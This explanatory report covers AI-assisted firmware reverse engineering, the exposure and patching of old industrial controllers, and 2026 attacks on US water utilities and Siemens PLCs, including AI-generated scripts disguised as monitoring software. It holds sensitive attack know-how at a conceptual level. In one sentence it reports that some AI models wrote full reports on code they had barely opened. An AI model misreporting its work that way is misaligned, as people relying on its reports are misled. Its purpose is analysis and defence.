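# AI Reverse Engineering of Firmware and the Security of Old Industrial Controllers

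## How controllers, firmware and reverse engineering work

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer stores in a device to run it at the lowest level. Home routers, tractors and hospital equipment have it, and so do the industrial controllers that open valves and start motors in factories and utilities. Manufacturers seldom publish its source code, so anyone else who needs to know what the firmware does, whether to attack, defend or repair the device, must reverse engineer it. Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions from the product itself, without the source code or design documents. This used to take scarce specialists weeks or months. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps towards a goal, can now do much of the work, and this changes the time and expertise needed to break into, secure or repair a controller.

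### A pumping station and its two kinds of software

A small station that pumps drinking water up to a tank might have a level sensor in the tank, two pumps, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) in a cabinet on the wall. A PLC is a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, motors or breakers. This one starts a pump when the water drops below a set level and stops it when the tank is nearly full. If a pump fails to start, the PLC switches to the other one and raises an alarm. The PLC repeats a loop in which it reads its inputs, runs the plant's program and writes its outputs, as *PLC-BinX* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each pass takes milliseconds. If a pass runs too long, a watchdog timer puts the controller into a fault state, according to *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 133 papers on PLC security. An operator follows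 the water level on a screen, and an engineer occasionally connects a laptop to change the set levels or rewrite the program. Computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT.

The control program contains the logic specific to one plant, such as which output starts which pump, at what level, and after how long a delay. A contractor might write it in ladder logic, a graphical language that imitates the relay panels PLCs began to replace in 1968. The firmware comes from the manufacturer and is the same in every unit of that model and version. It starts the processor, answers messages on the network port, checks passwords if there are any, and loads and runs the control program. Engineers change the control program whenever the plant changes, but they may leave the firmware unchanged for the life of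 the device.

In practice, the boundary between the control program and the firmware is often weak. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, examined 45 OT product families from ten manufacturers. Most of the systems turned the control program into machine code that ran directly on the main processor, and all but one of these product families lacked a sandbox to confine it. On many such devices, a hostile control program can take over the whole controller. The distinction still matters for detecting tampering. An engineer can compare the control program in the PLC with the copy on file, but altered firmware can falsify the outputs while the control program looks untouched. For this reason, *SRLR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on PLCs, treats firmware-level attacks as stealthier.

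### Long service lives and open protocols

Office computers last three to five years, while operational technology (OT) equipment lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (McNamara, 2026) describes modern software running inside systems that are 30 years old.

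Old controllers often go without updates or replacement, mostly for practical reasons. A pumping station supplies water every day, so its owner has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Both the manufacturer and the owner need to test a software update before installation, and some plants must then revalidate the system. Old controllers often lack the memory or computing power for added security functions. Replacing the PLC is an even bigger job because someone has to rewire the cabinet, convert the control program and prove that the pumps behave as before. Few owners see a reason to replace a controller that has run without trouble for twenty years.

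The lack of authentication has a similar history. An engineering protocol is the network language that engineers' software uses to read and reprogram a controller. The older ones date from when control networks were isolated from other networks, so anybody able to send a message was presumably already on site. Designers cared about reliability. A login also carries a risk, because an operator locked out during a flood cannot start the pumps, and Stouffer and colleagues rule out any security measure that impairs safety. Owners later connected these networks to office systems and sometimes to the internet, but the protocols stayed the same, and many have "no authentication at any level", according to the handbook.

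Few owners use the secure versions of industrial protocols, although MeriTalk quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying they have been available "for over two decades". CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why, according to WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of downtime among the obstacles described in the guidance.

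### Reverse engineering, step by step

Reverse engineering starts with obtaining the firmware. Manufacturers often post it as an update file. If they don't, an analyst reads it out of a device, possibly a second-hand one. Wetzels and colleagues found no encryption or deliberate scrambling in the firmware they examined, but much of it was in proprietary file formats that an analyst has to decode first.

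Next the analyst identifies the processor, because the same bytes mean different instructions on different chips. Phones and office computers run almost entirely on two processor families, ARM and x86. In the OT sample those two accounted for 57%, PowerPC for another 24% and SuperH, a family common in Asian products, for 12%. The operating systems varied even more. The most common, VxWorks, had a 22% share, and 11% of the firmware ran on a custom system. The three researchers write that this variety makes reverse engineering "more expensive and less scalable".

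A disassembler then translates the machine code into a list of processor instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something close to the C code that programmers originally wrote. This step has been automatic for years on common processors. The result is readable, but compilation strips out most names and comments, so a routine that checks a password may appear as one numbered block among thousands.

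Much of the expert's time went into working out what those blocks do. Votipka, Rabin and Micinski (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, studied 16 practitioners and found that they first take an overview of the program, then scan its parts, then run focused experiments on the few that matter. With controllers, the network is a good place to begin. Wetzels and colleagues recorded the messages that each device exchanged, then searched the code for the routines that parse and compose them. This let them interpret fields that they could not understand from the recordings alone. Conventional automation is of limited help with this kind of inference. The tool that Jia and colleagues built for compiled control programs identified without error which toolchain had produced a file, but its precision and recall were both around 50% when identifying which of 22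 functions a program performed.

The last step is testing, because a flaw that seems obvious in the code may have no effect on the running device. The analyst tests the flaw on real hardware or rehosts the firmware, which means running it in an emulator. Rehosting avoids risk to the hardware, but the firmware depends on clocks, sensors and communication chips, and somebody has to work out how the emulator should imitate them.

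Before AI agents, reverse engineering one proprietary protocol took between a day and two person-weeks, and a complex system with several protocols took five to six person-months, according to figures published in 2022 by Forescout, the security company that employed Wetzels and dos Santos. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) gives about 36 hours for controllers from WAGO and Hollysys and about 50 hours for one from Nandaauto, but this covers only the work of understanding the instructions and format of the control programs they accept.

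AI agents have cut the reading time most sharply. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study, and scored both the models' and the people's understanding out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the ten best people on each program. They needed about 11 minutes, while the best people needed 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. The other six models were less reliable, and some of their worst runs ended in full reports on code that the model had hardly opened. Both programs were exercises much smaller than a controller's firmware, and size is an obstacle. When Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% of them, depending on the group, were too long for a model to hold at once, even with room for a million tokens of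 text.

Testing has changed less. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a search for flaws in the firmware of small embedded devices. The AI agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and handle the hardware for it, and it failed to pinpoint flaws correctly unless people insisted on validation. A test bench for an industrial controller costs more, and a failed experiment may ruin the device.

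### Four ways to interfere with a controller

An intruder who can reach the pumping station's PLC can interfere with it in four ways, which require very different amounts of firmware knowledge.

The easiest way to attack a controller is to use an open protocol or a default password. If the PLC accepts commands from anyone, an attacker can use the manufacturer's own engineering software to stop a pump or load a new control program. Default passwords are usually easy to find in the product manual. In 2000 a man whom the local government in Maroochy Shire, Australia, had turned down for a job used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of a sewage system as many as 46 times. He altered the data for particular pumping stations and released about 264,000 gallons (a million liters) of raw sewage. Stouffer and colleagues' account of the attack doesn't mention any tampering with firmware.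 CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide for buyers of OT equipment, warns that attackers can easily exploit weaknesses of this sort "across multiple victims". Forescout's figures suggest that a proprietary protocol delays an intruder who lacks the engineering software by perhaps one day or two weeks.

Exploiting a known flaw, a mistake in the firmware that somebody has already found and published, takes somewhat more effort. The intruder has to check that the station's PLC runs an affected version and then obtain or write an exploit, which is code or input that uses a flaw to make a device do what its owner did not allow. If a working exploit is already in circulation, the intruder may not need to understand the firmware at all, though porting an exploit (adapting it from one device model to another) takes some understanding.

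To find a new flaw, an intruder must go through the whole sequence, from obtaining the firmware to testing. The usual goal is remote code execution, the ability to run one's own instructions on the device over a network. The manufacturer does not know of the flaw, so it has no patch ready.

Altering the firmware is the most demanding option, because the intruder has to understand it well enough to change it without stopping the controller, and then has to get the device to accept the result. Signed firmware carries a cryptographic signature that the device checks before accepting it, which blocks the simplest attempts, but 78% of the devices that Wetzels and colleagues checked had no such protection. López-Morales and colleagues put firmware modification in their most severe class of damage because it can give the attacker hidden control of the physical process. Wrecking firmware is much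 easier than rewriting it. In the attack on Ukrainian power companies in December 2015, intruders remotely operated breakers at more than 50 substations and also corrupted the firmware of devices that connected substation equipment to the network. Corrupting that firmware presumably took far less knowledge than making a working, concealed change would have.

### What it costs per device

A short formula captures how these efforts add up:

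average cost per device = F/N + m

Here F is the one-off effort of understanding a device model, N is the number of devices reached, and m is the effort each further device takes. For an attacker, m includes finding the next pumping station, getting onto its network and learning what its PLC controls, because control programs differ between sites even when the firmware is the same. Suppose F is six person-months (about 960 hours), the top of Forescout's range, and m is two hours. The table shows the average hours per device for this F and for a tenth of it.

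| Devices reached (N) | F = 960 hours | F = 96 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 hours | 11.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.1 hours | 2.0 hours |

The cheaper analysis cuts the cost of attacking a rare model by nearly 90%, but it makes almost no difference for a common model, because F was already divided among many targets.

This is also why obscurity once gave some protection. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reach a similar conclusion about criminals who want money. They value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so criminals mostly left small products alone, even poorly defended ones. A controller model with a few hundred units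 in service was in much the same position, because few people could read its firmware and those who could had better-paid work available.

The protection was always partial. It did not cover open protocols or default passwords, because F is close to zero for them. It also did not stop attackers who wanted one particular plant and would spend whatever it took. Stuxnet, the worm that came to light in 2010, changed the logic in Siemens controllers to disrupt Iranian centrifuges. Some equipment is also less rare than it looks. López-Morales and colleagues note that CODESYS, a software package that runs control programs, supports about a thousand device types from more than 500 manufacturers, so a flaw in it may affect far more devices than a flaw in any single model would. Stouffer and colleagues tell organizations not to rely on obscurity.

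The manufacturer has the source code, but F is much the same for everyone else, whatever their purpose. A Forescout researcher told SecurityWeek that criminals can buy the products second-hand and follow the same process as the professionals, and that a group could finish six person-months of work in a couple of months. A utility that wants to check its own PLCs must read the same firmware, and so must a mechanic who wants to fix equipment whose software restricts repair to the manufacturer and its dealers. They differ in N and m. An attacker can spread F over every unit within reach, while a small water utility may own four and bears a quarter of F for each unless it shares its findings with other owners. A lower F should therefore help the utility a great deal, but it still has to schedule the outage, send someone to the station and test the pumps afterwards, while an attacker working over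 a network may need only minutes for the next device.

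## How many old controllers are exposed, and how many can be patched

The number of devices an attacker can reach, N in the cost formula, is partly public. Several companies scan the whole internet for exposed controllers, meaning those that anyone can reach online. Their totals for 2025 and 2026 range from about 68,000 to about 180,000 devices, and much of the variation is due to different methods. The scans also give some idea of how many owners install updates, though certain older models have no update available.

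### The counts

Censys, which sells internet scan data, published the newest total in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). It found about 134,000 hosts (addresses where a device responds) running industrial services in early 2026, 4% more than in 2024. The United States had 32% of them, or more than 40,000, and Turkey came second with fewer than 10,000. Europe's share fell from 36.5% to 32%, with France, Italy and Belgium accounting for about 85% of the decline.

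Other groups reported different totals. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports about 180,000 addresses a month during 2025, based on scans by the security company Bitsight. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) reports about 150,000 in January 2025. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) reports 68,243, found using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

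Only some of these devices are PLCs, and a great many are building controls for heating, lighting and the like. When Censys (2024) left out the known building protocols, its US figure fell from more than 40,000 to 18,000. The totals also mix old controllers with new ones, although model names give some hint of age. Among devices using EtherNet/IP, a common factory protocol, Rodda and Mavroudis found more of Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1400 than of any other model. Among those using Siemens' S7 protocol, the S7-1200 and the older S7-300 were the most common. More recently, on August 3, 2026, Forescout found 4,407 exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide, 2,844 of them in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026).

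### How a scan works, and how it miscounts

*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases of a scan in detail. The scanner first sends a short probe to many of the 65,536 ports at every address and records which ports respond. It then tries to start an exchange with those ports in a particular protocol. A device that completes the exchange often reports its manufacturer and model, and sometimes its firmware version.

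Counting hosts by open ports alone badly inflates the total, because unrelated services use the same port numbers. Mladenov and colleagues got about 23 times as many hosts when they counted this way. Loose labeling has a similar effect. In August 2024, Durumeric and colleagues, who work for Shodan's competitor Censys, could confirm only 2,600 of the 216,000 devices that Shodan reported as running CODESYS. Shodan had searched replies for two ordinary words that hundreds of thousands of web servers also send.

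It is harder to remove honeypots from the count, which are decoy computers that security researchers set up to imitate controllers and record attacks. To identify decoys, Mladenov and colleagues looked for hosts in data centers, hosts with implausibly many open ports, and hosts that still had the default settings of known decoy software. By these tests, about 15% of the hosts were decoys in April 2024 and about 25% in January 2025. Over those nine months the total number of hosts rose from 140,000 to 150,000, but the number of apparently real devices fell from about 120,000 to about 112,000. Censys reports 4% growth since 2024, which is small enough that additional decoys could account for it.

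Duplicates are common because many controllers connect through mobile modems whose addresses change, so one controller can be counted several times. This is why Umbelino prefers monthly to yearly totals. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019), in *Industrial Control Systems*, started with 111,873 EtherNet/IP responses that Shodan had collected over three weeks in December 2018. After removing bad data, repeat sightings and decoys, they had 8,970 devices. Counts also varied in the summer of 2026, when several organizations published figures for exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States that ranged from about 1,512 to about 4,148. The security company Flare compared them and found that they differed because of the methods used, not because exposure had changed, according to WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026).

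Scans also miss devices. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys finds 98% of services on the ten busiest ports but only 62% across all ports, and owners often put controllers on unusual ports. A controller behind an office firewall does not appear in scans, although an intruder who gets into the office network may be able to reach it.

### A product family with no update

What an owner can do about a flaw depends first on whether the manufacturer has fixed it. The 750 series from the German manufacturer WAGO shows how this can vary within one product family. Many of its PLCs, and the couplers that connect sensors and motors to them, run on Nucleus, a small operating system now owned by Siemens. In November 2021 the German coordination center CERT@VDE published advisory VDE-2021-050 about twelve flaws in the Nucleus network code. The worst of them may let an attacker who can reach the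 device run code on it without a password. CERT@VDE's *WAGO* (2021) covers 21 models:

| Models in the 750 series | Flaws | Update |
|---|---|---|
| PLCs 829, 831, 852, 880, 881, 889; couplers 331, 352 | all twelve | none available |
| PLCs 882, 885 | all twelve | on neither the fixed list nor the no-update list |
| PLCs 823, 832, 862, 890, 891, 893; couplers 332, 362, 363, 364, 365 | three | firmware 10, mostly from January 2022 |

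The eight older models in the first row run the first version of Nucleus, for which WAGO had no update. The models that did get an update were less seriously affected, with only three of the flaws, none of which allows remote code execution.

WAGO advised the owners of these eight models to isolate them in separate network zones, watch the traffic for anomalies, and disable or block the services for file transfer, automatic address assignment and name lookup. Such protections, placed around a device whose flaw nobody can fix, are called compensating controls. Seven of the twelve flaws are in the file-transfer and address-assignment code, so turning those services off helps a good deal. The other five are in the basic handling of network messages, which a networked controller needs.

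WAGO also told owners to check the advisory regularly for an update. Five years later, there does not seem to be one. The individual flaw descriptions are now dated August 2026, but the revision history has only one entry, from November 16, 2021, and the list of models without an update has not changed.

It is unclear how many controllers of these eight models are exposed. *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023) reports that an April 2023 search for WAGO controllers and a line of power meters found between 2,000 and 4,000 exposed devices, nearly all of them WAGO's. The results were not separated by model. Forescout has since used one of the models as the target for a working exploit.

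### How one flaw reaches many manufacturers

Few people who buy a WAGO controller have heard of Nucleus, the software inside some of them. Manufacturers license an operating system or network software, build it into their firmware and may stay on the same version for years. When somebody finds a flaw in it, the supplier corrects its current version. Each manufacturer then has to work out which of its products contain the code, then rebuild, test and publish the firmware. Each owner then has to install it. The Nucleus flaws also affected Siemens' own Desigo and APOGEE building controllers, and again the fix depended on the model. Siemens gives a corrected version for the APOGEE PXC controllers but lists the MBC and MEC controllers as vulnerable in all versions.

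This chain often breaks. Before its work on controllers, Forescout spent more than a year examining shared network software in a project called Memoria. Wetzels and Hassanien report that only 22.5% of potentially affected manufacturers issued a public advisory, and fewer than 10% of affected manufacturers published patches. Some manufacturers never hear of a flaw. In 2016 the company Exodus Intelligence described one in IPnet, a network package from Wind River, but the flaw did not get an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. When Forescout came across it again five years later, it was still unaddressed in Rockwell PLCs, ABB controllers, infusion pumps and Siemens gas turbines.

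An exploit for a shared flaw seldom works on every affected product without porting, because the products differ in processor, memory layout and settings.

### Coding errors and missing authentication

The Nucleus flaws are coding errors. In most of them, a programmer left out a check on the length or form of incoming data, and adding the check fixes the flaw without changing how the device works. OT:ICEFALL, which Forescout ran in 2022 and 2023, was mainly about products that were insecure by design. It covered 61 flaws in more than 100 products from 13 manufacturers. A PLC that accepts commands from anyone who uses its engineering protocol is working as its designers intended. To add a login, the manufacturer has to change the protocol, the firmware and the engineering software on every customer's laptop, and anything else that communicates with the PLC must change too.

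Older hardware may not be able to support newer security features. In 2014, Siemens introduced a version of its S7 protocol with encryption and authentication. The S7-1200 received it through a firmware update, but Rodda and Mavroudis point out that the update did not work on the S7-300. An S7-300 with the latest firmware still lacks that protection. Schneider Electric's ION power meters used to send the username and password unencrypted with every message. The company added an encrypted alternative to three product lines but left it off by default.

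Manufacturers also make mistakes when they add authentication. Emerson's ControlWave controllers originally received passwords as plain text, and the company replaced the scheme twice, both times with a faulty one. The second replacement was undocumented, so owners had no way of knowing that the first was unsafe. Wetzels and Hassanien argue that a bad patch can be worse than none, because it alerts attackers to the flaw and reassures the owner. Patch statistics can also mislead, because a device can count as patched and still accept commands from unauthorized users.

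### How long patches take

Manufacturers published an advisory an average of 178 days after Forescout first told them about the OT:ICEFALL flaws, and 75 days after Forescout made the flaws public. The patch could take longer. Schneider Electric released the patch for one flaw in its Modicon M340 controller 83 days after the advisory.

More recently, Umbelino reported that 26% of advisories had neither a patch nor any advice on protection. This figure seems to come from the security company Dragos's review of 2025. It would not include WAGO's advisory, because WAGO did give advice. The share of advisories without a patch is presumably higher than 26%.

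The firmware versions that exposed controllers report are evidence of how long owners take to patch. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a remote code execution flaw that had been public since January 2018, more than seven years earlier. Nearly 200 were missing a fix from July 2021, but Rockwell was still offering that flawed version for download and did not appear to have issued a warning. Owners of Siemens equipment did better, but about half of the S7-1200 controllers were unpatched.

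These figures show how many devices were still unpatched after a certain time, not the average delay. The sample is also unusual, because owners who leave a controller open to the internet are probably slower to update than most, and some of the "controllers" may be decoys with invented version numbers. Even so, a flaw that stays unpatched on 1,200 devices for seven years gives an attacker plenty of time to write an exploit, with or without AI.

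### Vulnerable, exposed and able to cause harm

Reports on this subject often fail to distinguish between the number of controllers that are vulnerable, the number that are exposed, and the number that could cause physical harm. A controller is vulnerable if it has a weakness that an attacker could use, and exposed if an attacker can reach it from the internet. It can cause physical harm if whoever controls it could damage equipment, interrupt a service or endanger people. A WAGO 750-881 on an isolated factory network is vulnerable but not exposed. A decoy set up to attract attackers may be vulnerable and exposed, but it cannot cause physical harm.

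The attacks on US water utilities that began in July 2026 apparently required no exploit. The attackers set new passwords on exposed Rockwell controllers and changed their network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor their equipment. Forescout said this was possible without exploiting any flaw. A patch for the 2018 flaw would therefore not have prevented the attacks. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (FBI and EPA, 2026) identified the targets as MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers and had reports from at least seven states by July 30. CyberScoop later put the number at 12 or more. The effects included pressure loss and flooding, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026), and some towns had to boil their water. Cheek (2026) writes in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* that the attackers briefly shut down the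 city well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota.

A scan can't show how many exposed controllers could cause harm, because it identifies a controller's model but not what it is wired to. The same MicroLogix could be running a fountain or a chlorine pump, and the harm also depends on whether staff can take over by hand. The available evidence is scattered. Censys found in 2024 that nearly half of the exposed water-system operator screens it identified could be manipulated without a login. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, which covers only 179 exposed devices, traced one to a national railway and two to national power grids.

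For most of the rest, only the owner knows what the controller does, and the owner is hard to find. About 70% of the hosts in Censys' count are on consumer or mobile networks, where the address identifies only the telephone company. Knowing the owner does not always help. Mladenov and colleagues wrote to four industrial plants in Germany about controllers they had found online. Ninety days later, none had replied, and the controllers were still online.

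## AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers in the United States

On August 19, 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were finding exposed Siemens S7 controllers in the United States with the same scanning services that researchers use, and were running AI-written scripts against them. The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the warning as joint advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies say the scripts rely on public information, known flaws and weak passwords. The advisory does not describe any reverse engineering of firmware.

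### What the agencies observed

The targets were the S7-200, S7-300, S7-400, S7-1200 and S7-1500 families, including the F-series safety controllers, which bring a machine or process to a safe state when something goes wrong. The agencies list the most targeted sectors as critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. They add that defense manufacturers also use S7 controllers and could become targets.

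The attackers used services such as Censys and ZoomEye to look for controllers that ran outdated software or were poorly protected. Some of the controllers they got into still had default passwords or barely any authentication. They communicated with the controllers through AI-generated scripts built around Snap7, an open-source library for Siemens' S7 protocol. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring software, so a security team that noticed one might mistake it for routine work. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control program.

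The agencies also report that the attackers read and wrote data blocks, the areas of memory where a Siemens control program keeps its values. In a pumping station, a data block might hold the water level at which a pump starts, and anyone who can write to it could change that level without changing the program itself. It is unclear whether the attackers changed any values at a working plant. The agencies include writing among the techniques in use, possibly for reconnaissance, testing or preparation, but their assessment of the attackers' purpose refers to "future write operations" that would cause disruption. Some of the writing may have been harmless tests, or may have taken place on controllers that the attackers owned.

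The five agencies think the attackers were probably refining their techniques against particular controller models and learning how the target plants worked, so that they could disrupt the plants later. The agencies do not name a group or a country.

### Open protocols, known flaws and public code

These methods would be among the easier ones for an intruder at the pumping station. The S7-300 lacks the authenticated version of the protocol, so if the owner has set no password, a script can issue commands without exploiting a coding error. The agencies say that attackers are developing exploits for controllers with known flaws, but they do not identify the flaws. The consultancy 1898 & Co. notes that the advisory lists no new vulnerability and concerns a change in what attackers can do, not a defect in a product. Old flaws would be enough in many cases, since Rodda and Mavroudis found many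 exposed S7-1200 controllers unpatched.

The agencies use the term "exploitation scripts" for programs that vary widely in how hard they are to write. Reading values from an unprotected controller takes a short program built on the library. Exploiting a coding error in the firmware takes much more knowledge, unless somebody has already published a working exploit. The agencies mention scripts for gaining access, stealing credentials and making a controller stop responding, but they don't say how many of each kind there were or how often any of them worked.

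For the simplest scripts, the one-off cost of understanding the device (F in the cost formula) was already close to zero, because other people had worked out the S7 protocol and published the result. Snap7 is also older than the language models that now write code around it. Forescout's estimate for working out a proprietary protocol therefore does not apply here, and AI does not save attackers that work.

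### Did AI "dramatically" cut the skill and time?

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing" the skill and time that attackers need to write scripts that work against industrial systems, but they give no measurements to support this. In the advisory, they don't report how long the attackers took, compare them with earlier attackers or estimate their skill.

There is also no public evidence that AI wrote the scripts. The agencies published no code, named no AI model, and did not explain how they concluded that AI was used. They may have evidence they cannot release, such as intercepted communications or account records from an AI company. They advise owners to watch for connections that look more like automated scripting than a human operator, but a script written by a person would produce the same pattern.

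The claim is plausible for some attackers. A person who can't program could gain a great deal from a model that writes the script, explains error messages and revises the code when a controller responds unexpectedly. The agencies particularly emphasize this rapid revision. A competent programmer could probably write a basic script around Snap7 in a few hours without AI, so AI would save little time. Because nobody has publicly identified the attackers, outsiders cannot tell which description fits them better.

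An attacker with a good script must still learn what each controller does. A number read from a data block could be a tank level or a motor temperature, and changing it at random may do nothing or may stop the plant at once and alert the staff. In the agencies' view, the attackers were conducting persistent reconnaissance, which suggests that they still had much of this work to do.

Some press coverage went further than the advisory. TechInformed opened its report by claiming that, with AI, attackers no longer need to learn how to write exploits for Siemens equipment. That is fair for scripts that use the open protocol, but the advisory contains no example of AI producing a working exploit for a coding error. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) describes AI helping attackers move between systems once they are inside a controller. The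 only technique the agencies list for such movement is the use of weak or default passwords.

### Responses from Siemens and OT specialists

A Siemens spokesperson said the company had "not identified increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities" in its industrial products, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026). The company said hackers were applying new techniques to possible misconfigurations that it had already described in July. In its security bulletin, Siemens refers to a "potential active threat", whereas the agencies say the threat is active and "not a theoretical risk". Siemens does say in the bulletin that threats to operational technology in general have intensified.

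These accounts may be compatible. A manufacturer doesn't normally see the traffic that reaches its customers' controllers, so it presumably learns of most attacks from customers or governments. Few customers would report an intruder who only read some values and whose script looked like monitoring software.

The same caution applies to the evidence from industry groups. Jon Braley directs threat intelligence at two organizations that help companies share security information, one for information technology and one for food and agriculture. He told the reporters that members had not mentioned any specific attacks, and he attributed many of the reported ones to "weak security processes and difficult-to-maintain hardware". Benny Czarny, chief executive of OPSWAT, which sells products meant to keep attackers out of critical systems, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes it much easier to create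 and modify such scripts. He still thought the main lesson was an old one, to stop giving attackers a path to those systems.

No one has publicly confirmed that the scripts had a physical effect. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* notes that the advisory does not mention any high-impact attacks. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes reconnaissance, development and testing but no confirmed destruction.

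### Other intrusions in 2026

Attackers used other methods to disrupt industrial equipment in the United States in 2026. The table compares the Siemens case with three others that federal agencies warned about.

| Equipment and date of warning | Attackers' method | Confirmed effects | Attribution in the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers, April and July | manufacturers' own programming software | altered control programs, disabled alarms, some disruption and financial loss | Iranian-affiliated group |
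| Fuel and chemical tank gauges, June | commands sent to exposed gauges | altered systems | none |
| Rockwell MicroLogix controllers at water utilities, July | new passwords and network addresses | loss of control, pressure loss, flooding | none |
| Siemens S7 controllers, August | AI-generated scripts and an open-source library | none | none |

The first of these cases is the most informative about skill. The FBI, CISA, the NSA and four other agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* on April 7, 2026, and updated it on July 22. It describes disruption going back to at least March. The attackers rented servers, installed the programming software that engineers use and connected to poorly configured controllers over the internet. They copied the project files, which contain the control program, then changed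 or deleted parts of the logic and falsified the values on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators.

At one site, the FBI found that the attackers had left the normal logic in place but added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. This takes a fair understanding of the plant, and so far nobody has shown that the users of the AI-generated scripts have that understanding. The Iranian-affiliated group did not need to read the firmware, because it could get much of this understanding from the project files, using engineering software that displays a control program in the form engineers edit.

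The same agencies point to an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, in which a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers and replaced their control programs. The agencies link the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a longer account of the group, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, on November 30, 2026. According to IntelFusions' summary of that research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building and rotating a set of more than 65 rented servers. It needed no custom malware, and because it probably used standard engineering software, its traffic could pass for an engineer's authorized work. The attackers in the Siemens case used AI-generated scripts to achieve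 a similar disguise.

The targets included water and energy organizations in the United States and the United Kingdom. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) presents this as a new campaign, but IntelFusions treats it as the one the agencies had exposed in their advisory. Separately, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) reported an intrusion at a small British power plant. The US sanctions in that headline targeted hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry, which is distinct from the Revolutionary Guard.

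Owners had also left the tank gauges open to the internet. TechInformed reports that the attackers gained access to gauges in the energy, chemical, transportation, and food and agriculture sectors and then modified them.

### The attacks on water utilities

The July attacks on water utilities had the clearest physical effects. Attackers disrupted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, according to Avertium, a security company. Besides the shutdown in Braham, there were communication failures, problems with automated controls, or both in Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain. The FBI and EPA report in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that at least one organization also found altered control programs at several of its sites.

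The alert does not mention AI. It suggests that another reason the attackers could reach so many utilities in a few days is that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims. A method that worked on one customer could then work on the next. In the cost formula, this lowers m, the effort each further device takes, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

SecurityWeek reported that there were no confirmed disruptions to the water supply, but utilities told the FBI that they had lost water pressure. The FBI's account is probably more reliable because it heard from the victims directly. The FBI and EPA warned that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. However, officials had no evidence that drinking water became unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, also from the George Mason center.

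Attribution came gradually, mostly from sources other than the agencies' alerts. In early August, Tenable wrote that attribution awaited a federal investigation, although the timing fitted the Iranian-affiliated activity. By August 18, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) had described the attacks as Iranian and "months in the making". Geller later identified the attackers as CyberAv3ngers. These attributions do not establish who was behind the Siemens scripts. The same people could be responsible, since the Iranian-affiliated group also targeted S7-1200 controllers, but the August advisory does not connect the two.

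### The FBI warning of December 5, 2026

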